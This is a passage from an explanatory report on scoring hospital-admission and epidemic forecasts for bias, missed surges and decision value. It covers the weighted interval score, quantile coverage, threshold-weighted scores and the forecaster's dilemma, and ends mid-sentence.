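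$$E_t = \beta e_t + (1-\beta)E_{t-1}, \qquad M_t = \beta\lvert e_t\rvert + (1-\beta)M_{t-1}, \qquad T_t = \frac{E_t}{M_t}$$

This version, known as Trigg's signal, stays between −1 and +1 and gives old errors less and less weight. For $\beta = 0.1$, Baylor University's *Monitoring and Revising Forecasts* puts the alarm limit at 0.5. Suppose $E$ is 0 because past errors have balanced, and $M$ is 10. If the forecast is then 20 too low every week, the signal is −0.18, −0.32, −0.43 and then −0.51, which triggers the alarm in the fourth week. That is soon enough to correct a lasting bias, but may be too late to prepare for a wave.

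### Splitting the weighted interval score

The weighted interval score (WIS) is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{Dispersion} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}(u_k-l_k)$$

$$\text{Under-prediction} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\max(A-m,0)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(A-u_k,0)\right)$$

$$\text{Over-prediction} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\max(m-A,0)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(l_k-A,0)\right)$$

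The earlier forecast has a median of 140 and one 80% interval from 110 to 170. The interval is 60 wide, so dispersion is 0.1 × 60 / 1.5 = 4. If 190 patients come, the outcome is 50 above the median and 20 above the interval, so under-prediction is (0.5 × 50 + 20) / 1.5 = 30. If only 90 come, over-prediction is 30 instead. The WIS is 34 in both cases, but only the first outcome leaves the hospital short of beds.

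Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* that a larger penalty for under-prediction or over-prediction doesn't prove that a forecast is biased. If 40, 60 and 130 admissions are equally likely, the correct median is 60. A single-number forecast of 60 then has an average under-prediction penalty of 70/3 = 23.3 and an average over-prediction penalty of 20/3 = 6.7, because demand has a long upper tail.

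The scoringutils software therefore also reports a relative measure of bias. For a forecast distribution $F$ and a continuous outcome $A$, it is:

$$B = 1 - 2F(A)$$

The measure is −1 if the whole forecast distribution lies below the outcome and +1 if the whole distribution lies above it. An outcome at the 0.9 quantile gives 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, whether the forecast missed by 5 patients or 500. An average near zero means forecasts were too low about as often and as clearly as they were too high. The WIS components show how many patients those errors involved.

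### Human and model forecasts in Germany and Poland

Two forecasts with nearly equal scores had opposite biases in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected forecasts of weekly cases and deaths in real time from October 2020 to March 2021. One was a crowd forecast that averaged the predictions of researchers and volunteers, usually about six people at a time. Another, the convolution model, predicted deaths from earlier cases by allowing for the delay between them.

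In forecasts of deaths two weeks ahead, the crowd and the convolution model had similar weighted interval scores (WIS), at 1.26 and 1.22 times that of an ensemble of other teams' models. But the crowd consistently predicted too many deaths, while the convolution model tended strongly to predict too few. The parts of the WIS that measure over- and under-prediction broadly matched these biases. The death forecasts covered only about a dozen weeks in two countries, so the small difference in WIS is poor evidence that either was more accurate.

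For cases, the ensemble had no systematic bias on the relative measure, but the WIS split showed a larger penalty for over-prediction than for under-prediction. In Germany, its forecasts were too low throughout October and too high after cases peaked in November. The over-predictions probably received larger penalties because they came when case numbers were high. Someone who looked only at the split might have lowered every forecast, which would have made the October errors worse.

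### Checking each quantile

Interval coverage doesn't show whether the misses were above or below the interval. Suppose a hospital has 100 weekly forecasts with 80% intervals, and demand is inside the interval in 80 weeks and above it in the other 20. Coverage is exactly 80%, but if the hospital staffs to the upper end of the interval, the 0.9 quantile, it is short in 20 weeks instead of the 10 it planned for.

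One-sided coverage exposes this. For each quantile, it compares the share of outcomes at or below the forecast with the share there should have been:

$$\delta_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum \mathbf{1}(A_t \le q_{\tau,t}) - \tau$$

In the example, no outcomes fell below the 0.1 quantile, so $\delta_{0.1}$ = 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. 80% fell below the 0.9 quantile, so $\delta_{0.9}$ = 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. Negative values at both ends mean that the whole forecast is too low. Intervals that were too wide would give a negative lower value and a positive upper one, and intervals that were too narrow would give the opposite signs.

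*Flusion* (2024) describes the model that came first in the 2023–24 FluSight season. The model's 50% intervals contained 58% of outcomes and its 95% intervals contained 97%, so they were somewhat too wide. The quantile check showed that the upper quantiles were about right and the lower ones were too low. Narrowing the intervals equally at both ends would have improved their coverage but made the upper quantiles, which a hospital would use for staffing, too low.

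Emergency departments can use the same check. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Patient Waiting Times in an Emergency Department* (2020) compares forecast and actual waits at 11 quantiles from 5% to 95%. With quantile regression, which fits each quantile directly, the share of actual waits at or below each forecast quantile was close to that quantile's percentage. A method based on similar past patients did much worse.

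Small counts need more care because outcomes often equal a forecast quantile exactly. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) counts each tie as half an outcome below the quantile. This helps, but a correct forecast can still look biased. If a unit has no emergency admissions on 60% of nights, the correct median is zero. Ordinary coverage of that median is 60% and the adjusted figure is 30%, so neither matches the 50% expected of a median. It is fairer to compare observed coverage with the coverage that the forecast distribution implies, including ties.

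A probability integral transform (PIT) histogram summarises all the quantiles at once by showing where outcomes fell in the forecast distribution. For each date, the analyst calculates $F(A)$, the forecast probability of demand at or below the actual value, and sorts the results into bins of equal width. The table gives invented results for 100 weeks.

| Forecasts | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth |
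|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Too low | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 45 |
| Too high | 45 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Too narrow | 35 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| Too wide | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

When forecasts are too low, outcomes pile up on the right. This follows from the definition, since high demand gives a value of $F(A)$ near 1, although Bracher and colleagues describe the two biased shapes the other way round.

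Bias can also look like overconfidence in the histogram. If forecasts are too low for 100 weeks of growth and too high for 100 weeks of decline, adding the two rows gives 50, 35, 30, 35 and 50. This U shape looks like the result of intervals that are too narrow. Widening them would improve the histogram, but the median would still be too low whenever demand was growing.

### Scoring the quantile a hospital uses

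Quantile checks count misses but ignore their size. Pinball loss includes both the size and the direction of each error:

$$L_\tau(q,A) = \tau\max(A-q,0) + (1-\tau)\max(q-A,0)$$

At the 0.75 quantile, each patient above the forecast adds 0.75 to the pinball loss and each patient below it adds 0.25. A shortage therefore counts three times as much as a surplus, the same cost ratio that makes 0.75 the critical fractile. The WIS is twice the average pinball loss over all the quantiles in the forecast. In the earlier example with 190 admissions, the losses at the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles are 8, 25 and 18. Their average is 17, so the WIS is 34.

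Averaging over quantiles can favour the wrong model. Suppose 140 patients arrive in eight weeks out of ten and 190 in the other two, and each of two models repeats its own forecast every week.

| | 0.1 quantile | Median | 0.9 quantile | Average WIS | Average pinball loss at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | 130 | 140 | 150 | **10.0** | 8.0 |
| Wide model | 80 | 140 | 190 | 10.7 | **4.0** |

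The narrow model has the better weighted interval score, mainly because the wide model's lower quantile is far too low. But the wide model is twice as good for a hospital that staffs to the 0.9 quantile and so never uses the lower one.

WIS also tends to favour narrow forecasts over wide ones. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves this for the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which WIS approximates. If a forecast has the right centre, halving its spread always gives a lower (better) expected score than doubling it. For a standard normal outcome, the expected score is 0.56 with the correct spread, 0.61 with half the spread and 0.66 with double. But demand exceeds the narrow forecast's 0.9 quantile 26% of the time, and the wide forecast's only 0.5% of the time.

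They also show that CRPS gives the same penalty whether a correct forecast is moved up or down by a given amount. It therefore can't reflect a hospital's greater loss from a shortage than from a surplus. Scoring only the quantile the hospital uses solves this, but the comparison then depends on the hospital's estimate of its costs. With extreme quantiles, the comparison also depends on very few dates, since demand should exceed the 0.98 quantile only about once in a year of weekly forecasts.

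In *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Kim, Mahoney and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid choosing a single quantile or score in advance. They combined 18 teams' forecasts of weekly US COVID-19 admissions, aiming to match the best team on every one of a broad class of scores that the true quantiles minimise. Over 127 weeks, their combination generally had lower average pinball loss than the COVID-19 hub's ensemble, especially at longer horizons. The main comparison used the learning speed that worked best in hindsight, so part of the advantage may not carry over to live forecasts.

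### Telling bias from chance

Even an unbiased forecast will rarely have a mean error of exactly zero. If errors are independent, the standard error of their mean is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of forecasts. Suppose a hospital's weekly forecasts were 4 admissions too low on average over 52 weeks, and the errors had a standard deviation of 12. The standard error is 12/√52 = 1.7, so the mean error is 2.4 standard errors from zero and looks statistically significant.

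But errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, so each extra week adds less information. If the correlation between successive errors is $\rho$ and fades steadily over longer gaps, the 52 weeks are worth fewer independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the hospital's data are equivalent to 17 independent weeks. The standard error rises to 2.9, and the bias is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, so it could easily be due to chance. But the test doesn't show that the forecast is unbiased. A 95% interval for the bias runs from about −10 to +2 admissions a week, and a shortfall of 10 might matter a great deal.

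Errors in forecasts made several weeks ahead are correlated even when the model is good. Four-week forecasts issued in successive weeks share three weeks of unforeseen events, so one unexpected rise in demand makes several of them too low.

Newey–West standard errors allow for correlation by estimating it at several time lags. *Dynamics and Forecasting of Emergency Department Presentations* uses this correction in a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether two models differ in accuracy by more than chance. SARIMA had an RMSE of 22.6 patients and Prophet 23.5, but the p-value was 0.575, so the test showed no clear difference between them. Analysts can apply the same correction when they test the mean error for bias.

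Errors for different places aren't independent either if the same wave passes through them all, as in the Pennsylvania counties. In their scoringutils paper, Bosse and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of all forecasts made on the same date before comparing models. They advise against formal tests of the PIT histogram in most applied work, because correlated forecasts undermine those tests too.

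A hospital checking for bias during growth may do better to count waves than weeks. An unbiased model would have about a 1 in 32 chance of forecasting too low during growth in all five of a hospital's past waves, provided the waves were independent and each forecast was equally likely to be too low or too high. Five waves may take five years to collect, so a hospital will often have to act on weaker evidence.

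### Reporting bias by horizon, site and phase

A single figure for bias can combine errors that need different corrections. In Germany and Poland, the convolution model tended to predict too few deaths, but less so at longer horizons, while the crowd tended to predict too many cases, mainly at longer horizons. Adding the same number to every forecast would have improved the forecasts at some horizons and worsened them at others.

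Errors can also cancel between hospitals. If forecasts are 10 beds too low at one site and 10 too high at another, the regional mean error is zero, even though some patients at the first site may have no bed. *Forecasting influenza hospital admissions within English sub-regions using hierarchical generalised additive models* (2023) therefore scores its forecasts separately at sub-regional, regional and national level, and compares forecasts made 7 and 14 days ahead where the results differ.

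Quantile checks have the same weakness. Coverage can look perfect when a quantile is too low in some cases and too high in others, as *Nearest-Neighbor Based Non-Parametric Probabilistic Forecasting with Applications in Photovoltaic Systems* (2017) explains for solar power. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) offers a more formal remedy by splitting the interval score to show whether the intervals are miscalibrated under particular conditions. This method could be extended to the WIS.

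Analysts should define phases by what forecasters knew at the time, such as whether the latest count had risen or fallen. If they instead pick out weeks because demand turned out to be high, even an unbiased forecast will look too low, as it did in the crowded waiting room example. In the ten-week example, admissions had just risen when the hospital made its persistence forecasts for weeks 4 to 7. Those forecasts were 30 too low on average, even though week 7 came after the peak. The forecasts for weeks 8 to 10, made after a fall, were 40 too high. A manager knows the direction of the latest change when the forecast arrives, so they can use a bias measured this way to correct future forecasts.

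Splitting the data leaves fewer errors in each group. A year of weekly forecasts divided into three phases gives about 17 weeks per phase, and if errors in consecutive weeks have a correlation of 0.5, each phase provides about as much information as six independent weeks. Hospitals can combine several years or similar sites to make the estimates more precise, but they should still report how many waves each figure is based on.

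## Which measures reveal missed surges and late turns?

A forecast can have almost no overall bias and still fail when demand changes. In the ten-week example, the persistence forecast is only 1 admission too low on average but 50 too low in the peak week. Measures that focus on growth, the peak or a capacity limit reveal such failures. They can also mislead, because judging forecasts only by the surges that happened favours a forecaster who predicts a surge every week.

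### Errors by phase

An analyst can calculate the mean error and the MAE separately for growth, peak and decline. For a phase $p$ with $n_p$ dates, the mean error is:

$$\bar e_p = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{t\in p} e_t$$

Scoring each phase of a wave separately can also show where an improvement comes from. The correction that Gibson and colleagues proposed reduced the overall error of COVID-19 admission forecasts, but across six US waves the benefit was noticeable only around the peaks.

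Taking the median error over time can also hide missed surges. Massey, Boennec and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France*, evaluated COVIDici, an epidemic model that forecast how many intensive care beds COVID-19 patients would occupy in 2021. They used the median because errors at the peaks were abnormally large, but they acknowledge that it mostly reflects performance between waves. In the ten-week example, the median absolute error of persistence is 25, and it would still be 25 if the error in the peak week were 500.

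*Early warning of Mpox outbreaks in U.S. jurisdictions* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives more weight to errors in weeks when cases grew faster. Applied to admissions, each week's weight is the observed increase, or zero if there was none:

$$w_t = \max(A_t - A_{t-1},\,0), \qquad \bar e_w = \frac{\sum w_t e_t}{\sum w_t}$$

Persistence has a weighted mean error of −43, worse than its ordinary mean error during growth (−35), because its largest errors came in the weeks of fastest growth.

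### The height and date of the peak

The error in a peak's height is the highest forecast value minus the highest actual value, and the error in its timing is the forecast date of the peak minus the actual date.

| | Persistence | Always 27 too low | Always 27 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height error | 0 | −27 | +27 |
| Timing error | 1 week late | None | None |

Persistence's highest forecast, 240 for week 7, matches the height of the peak only because the hospital makes it after admitting 240 patients in week 6. A fair test uses all the weekly forecasts that a model makes on one date before the peak. In week 4, persistence forecasts 140 for every later week, which is 100 too low at the peak and gives no peak date.

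Su and colleagues report both signed and absolute errors for peaks. Both are useful, because a forecast that is three weeks early one winter and three weeks late the next has an average signed error of zero. Su and colleagues score only the largest peak when a test period contains several waves, so a model could miss a smaller wave without affecting its peak score.

The definition of the actual peak also matters. Henríquez and colleagues take it from a smoothed curve. In the ten-week example, averaging each week with its two neighbours lowers the peak from 240 to 220. A hospital with capacity for 220 admissions would appear to have had just enough room, although it was 20 admissions over capacity in week 6.

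CDC's *Forecast Targets*, written for the 2015–16 influenza season, explains that forecasts of the peak help with allocating staff because patients surge in the surrounding weeks. CDC's *FluSight forecast hub* now invites teams to give each week a probability of being the peak, along with quantiles for the peak's height. CDC asks teams to keep forecasting after the peak seems to have passed, when they can give the right week a probability of 1. A season's average score therefore includes forecasts of a peak that has already happened, so scores broken down by forecast date are more informative.

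### Crossing a capacity level

For staffing, the most direct question is whether a forecast warned that demand would exceed capacity. A hit is a surge week that the forecast predicted, a miss is one it did not, and a false alarm is a predicted surge that didn't happen. Two rates summarise the counts:

$$\text{Hit rate} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}, \qquad \text{False alarm rate} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{weeks without a surge}}$$

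In the ten-week example, weeks 6 and 7 are surge weeks whether the hospital can handle 200 or 220 admissions.

| Forecast | Capacity 200, surge weeks caught | Capacity 200, false alarms | Capacity 220, surge weeks caught | Capacity 220, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1 of 2 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 |
| Always 27 too low | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Always 27 too high | 2 of 2 | 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |

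At a capacity of 200, the low forecast is perfect. At 220, it misses both surge weeks and the high forecast is perfect. Only the capacity differs, so a result at one capacity level is a poor guide to how a model would do at another hospital, or at the same hospital after it opens a ward. A hit can also hide a large shortfall. In week 7, the low forecast counts as a hit at a capacity of 200 because it predicts 203 admissions, but 230 patients come, so the hospital would prepare for 3 patients above capacity and get 30.

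Added up across all whole-number capacity levels, a forecast's misses and false alarms equal its total absolute error. When persistence forecasts 190 patients and 240 come, for example, it misses the surge at the 50 levels from 190 to 239 and is right at all others. Over the ten weeks, the total is 270 for each of the three forecasts. MAE therefore gives the same weight to a capacity of 110 as to one of 220, although only one of them may matter to the hospital.

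Massey and colleagues tested a range of overload levels, set as percentages of each area's intensive care occupancy in the first wave. Two weeks ahead, COVIDici did poorly on nearly all of these measures. It beat only persistence, and only on dates when an overload occurred and at levels above about 75%. Four weeks ahead, it beat both persistence and an autoregressive model at most levels when an overload occurred. Testing only one level and horizon could therefore have made COVIDici look either better or worse than the other models.

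Warning time is the interval between the first correct alarm and the start of the surge. At a capacity of 200, the low forecast gives one week of warning, because the hospital makes its forecast for week 6 in week 5. Persistence gives its first alarm in week 6, after the surge has begun. The high forecast gives an alarm in week 4 for week 5, which counts as false, but a hospital that acted on it would have had two weeks to prepare for the surge in week 6. An analyst can accept alarms that are a week early, but a wide allowance makes frequent alarms look better than they are. None of the three forecasts gives enough warning for a hospital that needs three weeks to open a ward.

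Massey and colleagues point out that a model can also have a large error because new restrictions or people's own caution prevented the peak it predicted.

If a forecast gives the probability $f$ of a surge, the Brier score measures its accuracy, with $y$ equal to 1 if the surge happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum (f_n-y_n)^2$$

A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if there is a surge and 0.09 if there isn't. Lower scores are better.

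### Rising, stable or falling

The ranked probability score (RPS) does the same for forecasts of direction. With $r$ categories in order from decrease to increase, it is:

$$\mathrm{RPS} = \frac{1}{r-1}\sum_{k=1}^{r-1}(P_k-O_k)^2$$

$P_k$ is the forecast probability of category $k$ or any lower category, and $O_k$ is 1 if the outcome was in that range and 0 otherwise. With three categories, a forecast that assigns all its probability to one category scores 0 if that category occurs, 0.5 if the outcome is one category away, and 1 if it predicts an increase and a decrease occurs, or the reverse.

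Kennedy and colleagues based their 20% limit for a two-week change on the 10% limit often used in surveillance indicators for a one-week change. The table applies the 10% limit to the ten weeks of admissions, comparing each forecast with the latest count.

| Forecast | Correct directions | Average RPS |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 3 of 10 | 0.35 |
| Always 27 too low | 5 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Always 27 too high | 7 of 10 | 0.15 |

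Persistence always predicts stability, so it scores worse than a forecast that gives each direction an equal chance, which would average 0.23. The other two forecasts follow the shape of the wave perfectly but get some directions wrong because of their bias. In week 3, the low forecast is 83 when the latest count is 100, so it predicts a decrease just as admissions begin to rise.

The share of correct directions is easier to understand than the RPS, but it doesn't measure how confident a forecast was. If admissions rose, a forecast with a 40% chance of an increase counts as correct, the same as one with a 100% chance, as long as an increase was the most likely category.

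CDC uses five categories, including a large increase and a large decrease, and defines them by the change in admissions per 100,000 people instead of by percentage. Any change of fewer than 10 admissions counts as stable. This prevents chance variation in small states from looking like a trend, but a tripling from 4 admissions to 12 also counts as stable. *A framework for classifying disease trends applied to influenza-associated hospital admissions* uses past seasons to set such limits. It found about as many stable weeks in 2022–23 as in 2023–24, but more large increases and decreases in 2022–23, so direction scores from different seasons may not be comparable.

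### How many weeks behind?

Makkuni and Joshi measured lateness in Pennsylvania by finding the shift at which weekly changes in the forecasts best matched those in demand. The correlation at a shift of $k$ weeks is:

$$r(k) = \mathrm{corr}\left(F_{t+k}-F_{t+k-1},\; A_t-A_{t-1}\right)$$

For the persistence forecast in the ten-week example, the correlation is 1 at a shift of one week, but it is 0.69 even with no shift, because demand tends to keep rising or falling for several weeks. A fairly high unshifted correlation is therefore no evidence that a model predicted a change.

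In France, the four-week persistence forecast was exactly the occupancy curve shifted four weeks later, and the autoregressive model's forecasts looked much the same. A model's forecasts must lag the actual curve by less than the forecast horizon to show any ability to predict changes in occupancy.

Correlation also ignores the size of errors. The forecasts that are always 27 too low and always 27 too high both have a perfect correlation with no shift. A forecast that predicted every rise and fall at half its true size would have one too. The lag is therefore useful only alongside a measure of error size.

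### Skill at change points

In 2024, researchers forecasting weekly COVID-19 hospitalisations in six US cities, including New York, Houston and San Francisco, proposed scoring the weeks of sudden change separately. They put each week into one of five categories for pressure on available beds, and one of five for trend, based on the change from the previous three weeks' average. They counted a week as a change point if its actual category differed from the previous week's, and they separated upward shifts from downward ones.

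The models combined past hospitalisations with wastewater measurements, vaccination rates and other data. Over 82 weeks, the forecasts of bed pressure were correct 75% to 89% of the time, depending on whether they were made one, two or three weeks ahead. The trend forecasts were correct 46% to 70% of the time. Both types of forecast were less accurate at change points, and the models predicted downward shifts better than upward ones. When the forecasts of bed pressure were wrong, they tended to reach the right category slightly late.

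The researchers compared their overall results with random guessing, which is right 20% of the time with five categories. A persistence forecast, which repeats the latest category, would have been a harder test. If the category changes in one week out of five, persistence is right 80% of the time one week ahead. At change points it is always wrong by definition, so predicting more categories correctly than persistence there proves little.

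Comparing errors in patients avoids this problem. Skill is the proportion by which a model reduces the MAE of persistence on a chosen set of dates:

$$\text{Skill} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{MAE}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{MAE}_{\text{persistence}}}$$

Over all ten weeks in the example, the low and high forecasts have a skill of zero. If change points are the weeks when demand crosses the capacity of 200, they are weeks 6 and 8. Persistence misses by 50 in those weeks, so the low and high forecasts have a skill of 1 − 27/50 = 46%. If change points are the weeks when the direction category changes, they are weeks 3, 7 and 8. Persistence then has an MAE of 23, and the skill of the low and high forecasts drops to −16%. Anyone reporting skill at change points needs to state the definition, preferably before seeing the results.

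### The forecaster's dilemma

Most of these measures select dates by their outcomes, which can favour the wrong forecaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed how, using 10,000 simulated outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part. The "unconditional" forecaster always forecast the long-run distribution. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast.

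| Forecaster | MAE, all outcomes | MAE, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | **0.64** | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | **1.16** |

If one standard deviation is 20 patients, the extremist forecast is 50 patients too high every day. It is by far the worst forecast over all dates, but on the busiest 5% it misses by an average of 23 patients, while the perfect forecast misses by 27.

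The same thing happened with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored forecasts for only the 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If managers examine forecasts only after such days, a forecaster can safely exaggerate the chance of high demand, because nobody checks the forecast when demand is normal. Hospitals create the same incentive to exaggerate if they review forecasts only after a winter crisis.

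The dilemma matters most when demand is hard to predict. In the simulations, the perfect forecaster still ranked first on extreme outcomes when a large enough part of the outcome was predictable. Evaluating forecasts only on surge dates is therefore more misleading for epidemic forecasts several weeks ahead than for forecasts of tomorrow's occupied beds.

### Scores that remain proper

A score is proper if forecasters can expect their best result by reporting what they believe. If $G$ is the distribution that a forecaster believes and lower scores are better, then for every other forecast $F$:

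$$E_G[S(G,A)] \le E_G[S(F,A)]$$

The Brier score, the RPS, pinball loss and the WIS are all proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of a surge. Over all dates, reporting 30% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, and reporting 100% gives 0.70. But if the hospital scores only the dates when a surge happened, reporting 100% gives a perfect score of zero. Massey and colleagues present Brier scores separately for dates with and without an overload. Readers need both sets, because COVIDici tended to over-predict at the top of waves and so had an advantage on overload dates.

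An older CDC score for the timing of a season had a similar flaw. According to CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, it was the logarithm of the total probability that a forecast gave to the correct week and the weeks on either side. A forecast that gave these weeks probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 scored ln(0.6) = −0.51, with higher scores better. If a forecaster believes that three consecutive weeks are equally likely, reporting this honestly gives an expected score of −0.27, but claiming to be certain of the middle week gives a perfect score of zero whichever of the three is correct.

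Giving surges extra weight instead of selecting them doesn't solve the problem. Lerch and colleagues explain that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. If errors on surge dates count nine times as much, a forecaster who believes in a 10% chance of a surge does best by reporting 50%, because the weighted chances of a surge (9 × 0.1) and no surge (1 × 0.9) are equal. Weighting errors by observed growth also rewards inflated forecasts. In the ten-week example, adding 43 to every persistence forecast cuts the growth-weighted MAE from 43 to 10, while the ordinary MAE rises from 27 to 45.

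One remedy is to subtract the false alarm rate from the hit rate. A forecaster who predicts a surge every week scores 100% on both, so the difference is zero. At a capacity of 200, the difference is 0.38 for the persistence forecast, 1 for the low forecast and 0.75 for the high one. With two surge weeks and eight others, one extra hit offsets four false alarms, but a missed surge may not be four times as bad for the hospital as a false alarm.

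Analysts can also choose dates by what forecasters knew beforehand, or by the forecasts themselves. Exaggerating then brings no advantage, because the chosen dates include some when no surge followed. In weeks 4 to 7 of the example, when the latest count had just risen by at least 10%, persistence has an MAE of 35, compared with 27 for the other two forecasts. For weeks 7 and 8, persistence predicted more than 200 admissions. Its forecasts averaged 235 but admissions averaged 205, so it was too high when it predicted a surge.

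### Threshold-weighted scores

Another solution is to weight levels of demand instead of dates. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the squared error of a forecast's probabilities at every possible level $z$. The threshold-weighted version multiplies each level by a weight $w(z)$ before adding:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS} = \int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}(A\le z)\bigr)^2\,dz$$

Here, $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that demand will be $z$ or less. If $w(z)$ is 1 above the hospital's capacity and 0 below it, the score counts only the forecast probabilities of exceeding capacity. It still includes dates without a surge, so false alarms raise the score and it remains proper. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with the threshold at the level that 5% of outcomes exceed, the score was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional forecaster and 0.575 for the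 extremist.

For a single-number forecast and a capacity of $c$, the formula reduces to a simple difference:

$$\left|\max(F,c)-\max(A,c)\right|$$

This measure sets every forecast and outcome below capacity to capacity, then takes the absolute error. The table gives the averages for the ten weeks.

| Capacity | Persistence | Always 27 too low | Always 27 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.0 | **5.4** | 7.8 |
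| 220 | 4.0 | **3.0** | 5.4 |

At a capacity of 220, the low forecast has the best score even though it misses both surge weeks. Demand exceeded capacity by 20 and 10 in those weeks, so the low forecast's errors above capacity are small, while the high forecast is 27 too high in both. The score is proper, but it penalises an extra empty bed as much as a missing one. If missing beds count three times as much as empty ones, the averages become 2.0 for persistence, 2.3 for the low forecast and 1.4 for the high forecast, which then ranks first.

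Weather forecasters already use such scores widely. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) recounts that meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did, as measured by a threshold-weighted squared error. Forecasters have also trained models on threshold-weighted scores to better predict extremes.

### Phases known only afterwards

Delphi could identify each state's peak period only after the season, but a manager has to judge the current phase during the wave.

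*Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that real-time estimates of the epidemic's direction differed most from later estimates near the peaks in hospitalisations, when the real-time estimates suggested that activity was still increasing. A manager who raised forecasts whenever these estimates suggested growth would also have raised them near the peaks.

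Errors also depend on the shape of the wave. Some of the New Zealand forecasts did badly near the peak, but others did not, possibly because growth and decline were gradual. COVID-19 forecasts lagged behind the rise at the start of the season. A model with small errors around one gentle peak may therefore not do well around a sharp one.

### Too few surges to rank models

Even a long test may contain only one severe surge. Parker and colleagues forecast COVID-19 admissions and occupied beds at five hospitals every week from July 2021 to May 2023. The forecasts did very well in normal periods and early in surges, but they didn't keep up with the rapid rise during the worst period. Only minor surges occurred from May 2022 to May 2023, so a test limited to that year would have missed the problem.

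With so few surges, hit rates are very uncertain. If a model catches four surges out of five, the 95% interval for its true hit rate runs from 28% to over 99%. Comparing two models is just as hard. If one catches all five surges and the other catches three, they differ on only two, and even if the models were equally good, the same one would catch both of those half the time. The usual statistical test would show a clear difference only if the models differed on at least six surges, all in favour of the same one. A hospital with one surge a year would need at least six years of forecasts, and by then its models would probably have changed.

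Counting weeks instead of surges can make the results look too certain. Massey and colleagues estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing at random from 38 weekly forecast dates. As they note, this treats the dates as independent, so their intervals are probably too narrow.

Threshold-weighted scores can't make up for a lack of surges in the test data either. Lerch and colleagues found that these scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at identifying the better of two forecasts. At extreme thresholds, they could rank the worse forecast higher. If demand never exceeds capacity during the test, the model that gives a surge the lowest probability gets the best threshold-weighted score. A hospital that chose its model after several quiet winters could therefore pick the one least likely to predict a surge in a severe winter.

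## What happens when forecasts are scored by the decisions they lead to?

Decision-based scores turn each forecast into a decision, such as how many nurses to roster or where to send ventilators, and measure the resulting loss. Threshold-weighted scores reflect a hospital's capacity, but they don't show what managers would do with a forecast or how well it would turn out. When forecasts are scored by decisions, some biases matter a great deal and others don't affect the score at all.

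### Quality and value

In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It has consistency if it matches what the forecaster believes, quality if it matches what happens, and value if it helps people make better decisions. MAE and the weighted interval score (WIS) measure quality.

A forecast can be accurate without helping anyone make a better decision. A verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. A model that predicts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly on most measures, yet it can still help a forecaster warn the public.

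A forecast's value depends on whether it changes a decision. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain the simplest case, in which a precaution costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$ if an event occurs. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of the event is above $C/L$. Suppose opening an extra ward costs £20,000 and prevents £100,000 of harm if a surge comes. The hospital should open the ward if the chance of a surge is above 20%.

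Suppose the surge comes. A forecast of 70% has a much better Brier score than one of 40% (0.09 against 0.36), but the hospital opens the ward either way. Raising the forecast from 15% to 25% improves the score by less, from 0.72 to 0.56, but it leads the hospital to open the ward, which saves £80,000. So a forecast's value doesn't rise steadily with its quality. Murphy noted that value can even fall as quality improves, if quality is measured by a single score.

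### From a loss to a score

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, give a general recipe for scoring a forecast $F$ by the decision it leads to:

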